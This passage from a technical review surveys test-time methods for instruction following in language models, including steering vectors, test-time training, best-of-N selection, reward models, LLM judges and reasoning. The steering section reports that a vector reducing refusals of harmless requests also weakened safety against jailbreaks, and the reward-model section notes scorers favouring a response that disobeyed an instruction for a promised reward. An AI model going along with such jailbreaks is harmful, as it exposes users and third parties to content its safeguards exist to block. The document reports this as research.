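The researchers chose which layer to steer by trying several on separate prompts and measuring how often the answers met the constraint. They also used GPT-2, a small older model, to detect text that was suspiciously easy to predict, which is often repetitive. They didn't steer if no layer helped, which was the case on all four models for the instruction to answer with one of three set phrases.

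### Results with and without the instruction

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reran this method with the original code. The table shows the percentage of format and language constraints met, averaged over types of instruction:

| Model | Neither | Steering only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 29.0 | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 39.1 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
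| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 19.8 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 30.8 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The vectors clearly contain information about the instructions, but writing the instruction in the prompt works far better. Adding the vector to a prompt that already has the instruction gained 9 to 12 points on two models and 3 or less on the others. On the two models with large gains, a judge model rated coherence about five points lower out of 100. A control that repeats the instruction at the end of the prompt would show whether steering does more than add emphasis.

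Some failures come from averaging over many prompts. For example, when each prompt requires the answer to end with a different sentence, the average can represent "end with a set sentence" but not which sentence. In another failure, adding the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the vector for "use this word" instead.

Heyman and Vandeputte suspected that steering does worse than prompting because it pushes every token about equally. When they measured how a prompt changes activations, they found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength at each token:

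strength = max(0, w · h + b)

where training determines w, b and the direction. On its own, their single-layer version met 54.9% to 66.1% of the constraints, still below prompting on three of the four models. Combined with the instruction, it met 83.2% to 93.1%, a gain of 7 to 24 points over the instruction alone. Coherence fell by up to six points.

These larger gains come from training on successful answers to the same types of instruction that the test uses. They may not carry over to new constraints, since Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on IFEval's constraints helped little with new ones. A new constraint needs a new vector, which takes fairly little effort to build because the original method needs no model answers. However, someone must know the constraint in advance and have a way to check whether answers meet it when choosing the layer.

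The comparison with prompting also depends on the steering method. On AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their answers, scores range from 0 to 2. Heyman and Vandeputte report these for two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained strengths, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

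The simplest steering method performs far worse than prompting, and on the smaller model its answers are also noticeably less relevant to the question. The best trained steering method performs slightly better than prompting.

Steering can also require changes to the prompt. According to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), most steering methods need the instruction separated from the task. Rewriting IFEval's prompts this way lowered an unsteered model's average score from 78.3 to 77.5.

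### Transfer to new prompt templates

A steering vector built from one wording might work only with that wording. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. Each vector is the model's average activation on 15 prompts with worked examples minus its average on 15 prompts without them. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

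Nadaf tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf built a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, which gave 4,032 pairings across all tasks and models.

Most vectors transferred well to other templates. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, nine tasks met the 10% minimum accuracy on the original template. Their average accuracy was 60.6% on the original template and 56.5% on the others. English-to-Spanish translation dropped the most, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Transfer was no better between similar styles of template than between different ones. Vectors that worked poorly on a new template had usually worked poorly on their original template too.

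Failure rates are harder to state because the paper's counts are inconsistent. One summary lists 4 failures among the 72 combinations of task and model, all on Mistral. But the transfer table for base Llama leaves out three tasks. On one of these, naming the category a word belongs to, base Llama scored 8.5%, compared with 90.2% for base Gemma.

Nadaf also counted cases in which two templates' vectors pointed in nearly the same direction but transfer accuracy was below 40%. The rate ranged from 34.9% to 77.6% across models. These figures appear to count each pairing at many layers, including layers where steering doesn't work, so they aren't failure rates for a well-chosen layer. They do show that transfer can fail even when the vectors are similar.

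The accuracy figures are probably too high, since Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and at least eight strengths. Some of the scoring is also lenient. For the task of giving a word's first letter, the program looks for the correct letter anywhere in a reply of up to three tokens, so a reply that repeats the word could pass.

This test changed only the wording, so a vector for antonyms still had to produce antonyms. Models that did better on a task without steering also tended to be steered more accurately on it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across tasks. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities a model already has. This fits the idea of coverage and suggests that steering would help little on a task the model can't do.

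### Side effects on unfamiliar inputs

A steering vector can keep its intended effect and still cause new errors when the inputs change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested this on models that answer from memory even when a passage in the prompt contradicts it. They used 256 training examples to build vectors that make a model answer from the passage instead. To preserve the model's ability to answer from memory, they included questions without a passage, paired with the memorized answer.

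They then tested three kinds of prompt. In the third kind, the passage is on a related topic but doesn't answer the question. For example, the question asks who won a basketball championship in 1994, and the passage names the winner in 1996. These are the accuracies before and after steering with an averaged difference, calculated from the baselines and changes in the paper:

| Model | Passage contradicts memory (%) | No passage (%) | Distracting passage (%) |
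|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Steering clearly succeeded in the first two columns, but with a distracting passage it made three of the four models almost stop giving the right answer. Four other ways of building the vector had the same problem, with losses of 10 to 25 points across all methods and models. The training examples produced vectors that push models to favour the passage, but none of the examples showed when a passage should be ignored.

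A second experiment steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the averaged difference, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of these requests, up from 84%. Its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 97% to 93%. When the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts written to get around a model's safeguards, the score fell from 55% to 27%. Safety under jailbreaks dropped by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

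Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects disguised harmful ones. They chose each steering strength by its effects on familiar kinds of prompt, so a weaker setting might have caused less damage. They compared steering only with the unsteered model, so it is unclear whether a prompt such as "always trust the passage" would have the same side effects.

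### Training on the test examples

Test-time training changes some of the model's weights for one task and then discards the change. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to tasks that come with a few solved examples:

1. Remove one solved example and put the others in a prompt, so that the removed one becomes a practice question with a known answer.
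2. Do the same for each example, with the others in various orders.
3. Train the model briefly on these practice prompts.
4. Put all the solved examples in the prompt and answer the real questions with the updated model.
5. Restore the original weights before the next task.

The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small addition:

W_new = W + BA

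B and A are narrow matrices, so a LoRA of rank 64 for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3% of the original 16.8 million. Removing BA is enough to restore the original model.

Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with ten solved examples per task:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5 |
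| Training on each example separately | 51.5 |
| Training on practice prompts in a single order | 55.7 |
| Training on practice prompts in many orders | 57.8 |

The full method gained 7.3 points over putting the same examples in the prompt. The form of the training data mattered a lot, since training on the examples one at a time gained only one point.

With test-time training, twelve tasks improved by at least two points and two got worse by at least that much. The largest gains included those on matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order. The score for evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because the task requires working through steps. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether test-time training works better than written reasoning on these tasks.

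Akyürek and colleagues also used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on synthetic puzzles, it solved 18.3% of the 400 public test puzzles. With test-time training, it solved 47.1%. But that result also relied on a vote over answers to rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle, so test-time training doesn't account for the whole gain.

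They had adjusted their settings on 80 of the 400 puzzles. Their best system, which also used a program-writing model, scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles, compared with about 62% on the public set. They suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, though the adjustments may also have inflated the public score. The ARC results are now mainly of historical interest, since the paper's comparison lists 82.8% for OpenAI's later reasoning model o3.

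### Updating without solved examples

Most users supply a question without solved examples, so *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) trains the model on the text of the test questions. It reduces the same loss as instruction tuning, but over the tokens of the input instead of the response, and gives more weight to inputs the model predicts poorly. The paper reports that improving the model's predictions of the inputs also improves its predictions of correct answers. In tests on specialised subject matter, the method improved performance by at least 20% over the original model. For a user, the most important comparison would be with placing the same text in the prompt.

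Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and updates a small probe instead. In *Online Reasoning Calibration*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, from the model's activations during reasoning, whether its current answer is good enough to stop. After each step without a stop, the probe updates its own weights as if the correct output had been "not yet". These updates adapt the probe to the current problem, so a later step must stand out from the earlier ones to end the reasoning.

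The probe was trained on 3,000 mathematics problems and tested on separate benchmarks. On MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-32B and a target error rate of 10%, a fixed probe saved 24.8% of the reasoning computation and the updating probe saved 67.0%, while errors stayed low. This is good evidence that updating at test time can help under a mild shift, as MATH-500 is also mathematics. The benefit is less computation rather than more correct answers. The method's formal guarantee on errors assumes that the problems used to set the stopping threshold resemble the test problems, which may not hold under a shift.

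### What each method can learn from a new task

A steering vector's direction is fixed before the model receives a new question. The question can affect how strongly the vector acts, as in the formula for c, but it can't add a requirement that was missing from the prompts used to compute the vector. A vector for "end with a set sentence" therefore can't supply the wording of that sentence.

In test-time training, the update itself depends on the new material. A single training step changes the weights to

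W_new = W − η · ∇L(W; test examples)

where ∇L is the direction that increases the loss fastest and η is the step size. If the solved examples follow a rule that appears nowhere in the original training data, the update can make that rule part of the model's behaviour.

However, putting the examples in the prompt gives the model the same information. Both methods used the same ten examples, so the 7.3-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard must come from using them more effectively. Training on questions without answers gives the model less information. For instance, it can familiarise a model with the vocabulary of a medical dataset, but not with an unstated convention for the answers.

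### Computing cost and ways to fail

Steering adds almost no computation per answer. Running an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes a few thousand more. Most of the extra computation happens beforehand, in running the paired prompts and searching for a layer and strength. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

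Test-time training takes much more computation for a single question. One training step takes about three times as much computation as reading the same text. Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 practice prompts per ARC puzzle, so one pass through them before the first answer can take about as much computation as reading 750 prompts. The computation per answer was lower on BIG-Bench Hard, because most tasks had 240 test questions that shared one update.

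*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) avoids training steps at test time by training a second network beforehand to predict a weight change directly from the question. That network has to learn in advance which changes are useful, so it could also have problems with unfamiliar tasks.

Steering fails when the direction is poorly chosen or applied too strongly, and Stolfo and colleagues saw some answers turn into repetition or nonsense. Test-time training can overfit to a handful of examples or learn the wrong rule from them. If the updates accumulate over many tasks, the model can also lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem in the field. Discarding each update after use prevents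 this gradual loss, but the model then has to relearn a task each time it comes up again.

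## Generating several answers and choosing or revising one

When a language model samples its answers, some will be better than others. Best-of-N takes advantage of this variation without changing the model:

1. Sample N answers to the same prompt.
2. Score each answer with a program, a reward model or a judge model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

A related method is to generate a single answer, check it against the instructions and have the model revise it. Unlike steering and test-time training, both this method and choosing among several answers can be used on models whose internals users can't access.

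### How often a good answer turns up

If each answer is good with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of getting at least one good answer in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is about 10% with 5 answers and 64% with 50. That chance stays at zero if the model has no probability of producing a correct answer, however many answers it writes.

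The formula doesn't cover finding the good answer among the others. Suppose a checker approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. With p = 0.02, it would approve 18 good answers and 98 bad ones out of every 1,000, so only about 16% of approved answers would be good. Sampling more answers wouldn't change that percentage.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several selection rules that need no checker, including majority vote. Voting suits answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers or labels, but it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. For longer texts, a program can choose the answer most similar to all the others. With 50 answers, this takes 1,225 comparisons, so Hariri and colleagues count the computation used for scoring separately from that used for generation.

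The model's own probabilities can be a poor guide too. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends them in parallel. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search with eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Keeping more partial answers either made no difference or lowered accuracy.

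### Coverage and the limits of an imperfect scorer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much selection can achieve when the scorer makes mistakes. Their analysis uses two quantities. The first measures coverage, by comparing the model's probability π(y) for an answer y with its probability π*(y) under a better source of answers:

C = average of π*(y) / π(y), over answers y from the better source

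A low C means good coverage. If the better source gives only the model's good answers, in their original proportions, C is 1/p, or 50 when p = 0.02.

The second quantity is the scorer's average squared error on the model's own answers:

ε² = average of (score − true quality)², over answers y from the model

Huang and colleagues assume that a selection method can only sample answers and see their probabilities and scores. They prove that, for C of at least 16, no such method can guarantee a shortfall from the better source smaller than

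¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 50 and ε² = 0.01, this is 0.18 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case result. For every method, some combination of model, scorer and true quality produces a shortfall at least this large, but the shortfall may be smaller on many real tasks.

The bound depends on coverage because the average error can be small even when errors on rare answers are large. Suppose good answers make up 2% of the model's output, and the scorer underrates them all by 0.7 but is exact on everything else. Then ε² is only 0.02 × 0.49, or about 0.01, even though the scorer is badly wrong about every good answer. If the model produces fewer good answers on an unfamiliar task, the scorer's average accuracy also becomes a weaker guide to whether it would recognise them.

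For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

C / N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. Such an answer has a 0.5% chance of appearing among 5 answers and a 63% chance of appearing among 1,000, and best-of-N would return it if it appeared. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow with N in this way.

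Their improved algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has separate settings for the number of samples and for how far to trust the scorer:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ) / β), choosing λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

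If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, best-of-N always returns the first. With β = 0.2, λ is 0.4 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, so the new algorithm returns the first answer about 63% of the time and the second about 37%. With β = 1, the weights are 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, which makes the choice much closer to uniformly random.

The weights limit how much selection can favour a rare answer. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, an answer with a perfect score of 1 gets a weight of 3, so the algorithm would return the worthless answer in the earlier example only about 3 times in 1,000, no matter how many answers the model sampled. With the right β, the algorithm's guarantee matches the lower bound apart from a constant factor, and it doesn't weaken as N grows. But the right β depends on C and ε, which users don't normally know.

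Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3 Mini with 8,192 answers per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided model, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, new algorithm | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
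| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection. The new algorithm prevented most of that damage but made little difference with Llama-RM. The MMLU figures have margins of error of about five points or more. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β but fix best-of-N at 8,192 answers, which may be far more than is ideal. On GSM8K, replacing OASST with Llama-RM helped best-of-N much more than changing the algorithm did.

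### Rewriting answers to follow ten instructions

At IBM, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, applied selection to rewritten answers. They built a test called ScaledIF from 538 IFEval prompts, replacing each prompt's constraints with ten new ones and excluding direct contradictions. Smaller versions have two, four, six or eight constraints. They call their approach instruction boosting, and its most successful version works as follows:

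1. The model answers the prompt.
2. It writes five revised versions of the answer, each meant to follow all the instructions.
3. A judge model estimates what share of the instructions each version follows.
4. The version with the highest estimate becomes the final answer.

When prompts contained ten instructions, Llama-3.3-70B followed 66% of the instructions in its first answers. Boosting raised this to 70% when the same model chose among five rewrites, and to 75% when IFEval's checking programs chose instead. Using the model as judge therefore achieved about half of the improvement available from choosing among the rewrites.

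The judge was right about 73% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would be right about 66% of the time on the first answers. Even with perfect checking, only 75% of instructions were followed, so each answer broke an average of two or three of its ten instructions. If failures were independent, only about 6% of answers would follow all ten.

Elder and colleagues compared several other procedures by the computation needed to write the tokens. In the one that needed the least, the judge listed the instructions the answer had broken and the model corrected the answer in a single rewrite. This gained less than choosing among five rewrites. Explaining each violation to the model made the correction slightly worse. Another procedure wrote a separate fix for each violation and then merged the fixes, which took much more computation for a small gain.

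Sampling five fresh answers used slightly less compute than sampling five rewrites but improved performance less. This agrees with Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that a model met more constraints when it had a draft to work from.

Rewriting an answer to satisfy the constraints can also make it respond less well to the question. Elder and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each answer was still related to the prompt. With ten instructions, 20 of the 538 first answers failed this check, and boosting caused 7 more failures. This rate is low, but the check would miss answers that stayed on topic but became less accurate or useful.

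Some instructions are also hard to follow together, such as writing 300 words without repeating any. Elder and colleagues tested the model on each pair of instructions in a prompt and counted how often it broke at least one. Their conflict score, the sum of these failures divided by the number of instructions, rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. But the number of pairs per instruction rose ninefold, so the average per pair hardly changed. The score also includes failures on instructions that are hard on their own, so it doesn't isolate conflict.

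ScaledIF takes 23 of its 26 constraint types from IFEval. It therefore tests whether a model can handle many familiar constraints at once, and the four-point gain may not carry over to constraints as unusual as those in IFBench.

### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

A scorer trained on one kind of task may misjudge answers to another. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models to pick the response that better follows an instruction, then measured their accuracy on 69 pairings of training and test data, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

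Some transfers were surprisingly good. A reward model built on LLaMA 30B and trained on Python programming reached 84% on questions about American history, though its average across all pairings was 66%. Reward models often made errors on tests designed to separate following an instruction from merely sounding right. For example, when a prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying an instruction, they often scored the disobedient response higher.

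Clymer and colleagues compared the LLaMA reward model with a rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the untuned model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, more often than it agreed with the correct answers. A reward model that follows this pattern would be of limited use in best-of-N, since it would tend to pick answers the model was already likely to produce.

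Clymer and colleagues also collected the 15 hardest pairings of training and test tasks into a benchmark and tried seven training techniques. The best technique, which finds a direction in the model's activations that separates good responses from bad ones, scored near or below chance on six of the 15. Averaged over the benchmark, it scored 12 points above the predictability rule, while reward models trained on the test tasks scored 48 points above it. The researchers chose these pairings because ordinary fine-tuning had done badly on them, so the results don't show how often a scorer would fail on a typical new task.

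Later work suggests that reward models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, though the size of the loss varies a lot. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the responses. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered it only to 70.3%. The survey concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly, especially those that output a score without writing an evaluation.

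*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) supports the last point with a test on mathematics. It compared two kinds of critic, which are models that estimate how well a solution will turn out. One kind wrote out its evaluation and the other didn't. The critic that did was modestly more accurate on familiar problems, but on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, its squared error was less than half of the other critic's. Writing out an evaluation may also help a critic judge answers to unfamiliar instructions, but this test didn't cover them.

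A scorer can also guide an answer while the model is writing it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that such a scorer, trained on Reddit-style prompts, outperformed other methods on two different sets of prompts, one made up of malicious questions. A reward model, not people, scored the results, so some of the gain could reflect that model's errors.

Guidance creates a second kind of shift even when the task stays the same. The scorer usually learns from the model's ordinary answers, so the more guidance improves the answers, the less they resemble its training data. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) train the scorer in rounds to address this. They sample four answers per prompt, train the scorer on the answers' rewards, use it to guide a new set of answers, and train it again on those. In their dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred the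 guided answers to the unguided model's 77.5% of the time. This method addresses the shift towards better answers, but a new type of task would still need suitable rewards.

### How reliable newer judges are

General-purpose language models can judge answers to a task without being trained for that task. Outsiders rarely know which tasks are unlike a model's training data, so researchers usually test these models on difficult cases instead.

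Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, asked judges whether a response met a single requirement. They first discarded the requirements on which four models agreed when checking the whole list at once. If the four agreed after checking a requirement separately, it went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, it went into the hard set, provided that two further judges, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed on the answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over met and unmet requirements, so guessing scores 50%:

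| Judge | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

The hard set is deliberately weighted toward disputed cases, so accuracy in ordinary use should be higher. o3's score may be inflated because o3 helped decide the labels. The labels matched human judgments in 85% of a sample of 160 cases, so even a perfect judge might not score much above 85%.

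Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they checked one requirement at a time and explained their reasoning. The judge in the IBM study checked all ten instructions in one prompt. Checking them separately might close more of the gap between 70% and 75%, but it would take ten times as many calls.

A judge used to choose between answers must above all notice violated constraints. In *MCJudgeBench*, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed 85.8% of constraints correctly. But the responses met 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%. Judges were less accurate on violated constraints and least accurate on partly met ones, which they often marked as fully met. If two answers differ only in such a violation, a judge that misses it can't tell them apart.

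A judge can also change its verdict when it repeats a check. Over five runs at a temperature of 1, between 3% and 35% of verdicts changed at least once, depending on the model. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that majority voting consistently improved judges of research and coding tasks, but with diminishing returns. Voting doesn't remove an error that a judge makes every time, and different judges can disagree systematically, as they did about the self-critique answers in Sun's study.

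### Selection compared with training on shifted inputs

A reward model can improve answers by choosing among them or by training the model that writes them. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared these uses on LLaMA 7B. One version had only supervised tuning. A second had further reinforcement learning against a reward model. The third used best-of-N sampling, returning the answer the reward model scored highest out of 16 from the supervised version. Including this third version helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

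The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts, with news articles as the shifted test. The instruction-following models came from AlpacaFarm and were trained on machine-generated instructions. Their shifted tests were a mixture of other instruction datasets and a set of prompts with several steps each. GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers.

Reinforcement learning outperformed supervised tuning on both familiar and shifted inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less familiar. But models trained with it gave much less varied answers to the same prompt. Such a model may therefore gain less from best-of-N than the supervised model did, because a scorer has little to choose from among 16 similar answers.

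These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised tuning also generalises well, even to much harder tasks, when the training data includes varied prompts and worked reasoning. The 2023 supervised model's weakness may have come as much from its data as from the training method.

### When selection can narrow the gap

Even perfect selection can widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks before narrowing it. Suppose a model gives a good answer 40% of the time on familiar prompts and 10% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The 10% could come from a 10% chance on every prompt, or from a 20% chance on half of the prompts and no chance on the rest. With a perfect checker, the success rates would be:

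| Answers per prompt | Familiar (%) | Unfamiliar, 10% chance on every prompt (%) | Unfamiliar, 20% chance on half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 92 | 41 | 34 |
| 50 | 100 | 99 | 50 |

With five answers, the gap grows from 30 points to more than 50 points in both cases. With 50 answers, the gap almost disappears in the first case but is still 50 points in the second, where the model can't answer half of the prompts at all. Sampling many answers to a small set of prompts with known solutions can distinguish these cases, but an average score on the unfamiliar task can't.

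The checker must also work on the new task. Constraints on form, such as word limits, are well suited to selection because a program can check them equally well on any subject, and the same programs can provide rewards in training. A reward model or judge should be tested on labelled answers from the new task, including enough bad ones to show whether it detects failures. Those answers can also help in choosing N, the number of answers to sample, because the point where more samples start to do harm depends on the scorer's errors.

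## Reasoning at length before answering

A model can use extra computation to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, instead of making several attempts and choosing among them. Users can ask for a chain of thought in the prompt, and developers now also train reasoning models that produce one by default, usually in a separate block.

### How written reasoning changes the answer

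Reasoning leaves the weights unchanged and adds text for the model to read while it writes the answer. If r is the reasoning, the probability of an answer y to an instruction I and input x is

p(y | I, x) = Σᵣ p(r | I, x) · p(y | I, x, r)

summed over everything the model might write as r. Good reasoning makes a good answer more likely, and bad reasoning makes it less likely.

Suppose a model that answers immediately is right 30% of the time on two tasks, one familiar from its training data and one unfamiliar. When it reasons first, it is right 80% of the time after a sound plan and 10% of the time after a bad one. If it finds a sound plan 70% of the time on the familiar task but only 20% of the time on the unfamiliar one, reasoning raises its accuracy to 59% on the first and lowers it to 24% on the second.

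Reasoning before answering could help or hurt a model's ability to follow constraints on form. A model that must use the letter q six times can list suitable words and count them before writing its answer. But the reasoning puts hundreds of words between the instruction and the answer, and can lead the model to add content that breaks a rule. Step-by-step reasoning beat every edit to the output scores in Sun's tests of truthfulness, but that result doesn't show whether it helps with constraints on form.

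### Lower scores when the prompt asks for reasoning

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and scored only the final answer. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints when they reasoned, most of them by 3 to 9 points. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The exception was Mixtral 8x7B, which rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. Every model also did worse when it reasoned on ComplexBench, whose instructions combine constraints that depend on one another.

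Li and colleagues read the IFEval answers and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped with some formats, such as valid JSON, and with unusual word requirements, such as exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when the model planned the content but forgot a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one. For example, some models added an English translation to an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

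They also looked for a cause in the models' attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when a model computes the next one. These weights add up to 1. If C is the set of prompt tokens that state constraints and aⱼ is the weight on token j, constraint attention is

α = (1 / |C|) Σ aⱼ  (j in C)

Attention to the constraints, averaged over the tokens of the answer, was usually lower with reasoning than without. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse than when reasoning improved it.

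Some of this drop is unavoidable. If a model spread its attention evenly, each token of a 100-token prompt would get 1% of it at the start of a direct answer, and 0.25% after 300 tokens of reasoning. The difference in attention between good and bad outcomes is more informative, but it is only a correlation. The model might attend less to the instruction because its answer has already drifted from it. An experiment that raised attention to the constraints and checked whether scores recovered would be a better test.

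### Four remedies and a simpler one

Li and colleagues tried four ways to repair the loss:

1. Put a few corrected examples of reasoning and answers in the prompt.
2. Have the model review its reasoning and answer, and revise them if necessary (self-reflection).
3. Let the model decide from the instruction whether to reason (self-selection).
4. Train a separate classifier to predict, for each instruction, whether reasoning will help that particular model.

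These are some of the IFEval scores:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Self-reflection | Self-selection | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
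| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |

The examples greatly lowered the Llama models' scores. On IFEval, self-reflection worked well for stronger models but lowered the scores of some very small ones. It also lowered the scores of 10 of the 14 models on ComplexBench. Self-selection raised every model's score on ComplexBench, but it did not change the IFEval scores of three Llama models, probably because they almost always chose to reason.

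The classifier was the most consistent remedy, and Li and colleagues recommend it. However, they measured its gains against prompted reasoning, and most models still scored slightly lower on IFEval with the classifier than with no reasoning. They also trained the classifier on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, so its training data included the same kinds of constraint as the test. On these results, leaving reasoning off would have been simpler and about as good for unfamiliar constraints.

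### The same weights with thinking on and off

Asking a model to reason also changes the prompt, and some models may handle the extra instructions badly. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this problem by testing Qwen3 and Hunyuan models with their built-in reasoning switch on and off, keeping the weights and task prompt the same. The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts for which a model met every constraint, under strict scoring and greedy decoding. The last two columns show how many prompts went from fail to pass, or from pass to fail, when thinking was turned on.

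| Model | Off | On | Change | Fail to pass (%) | Pass to fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
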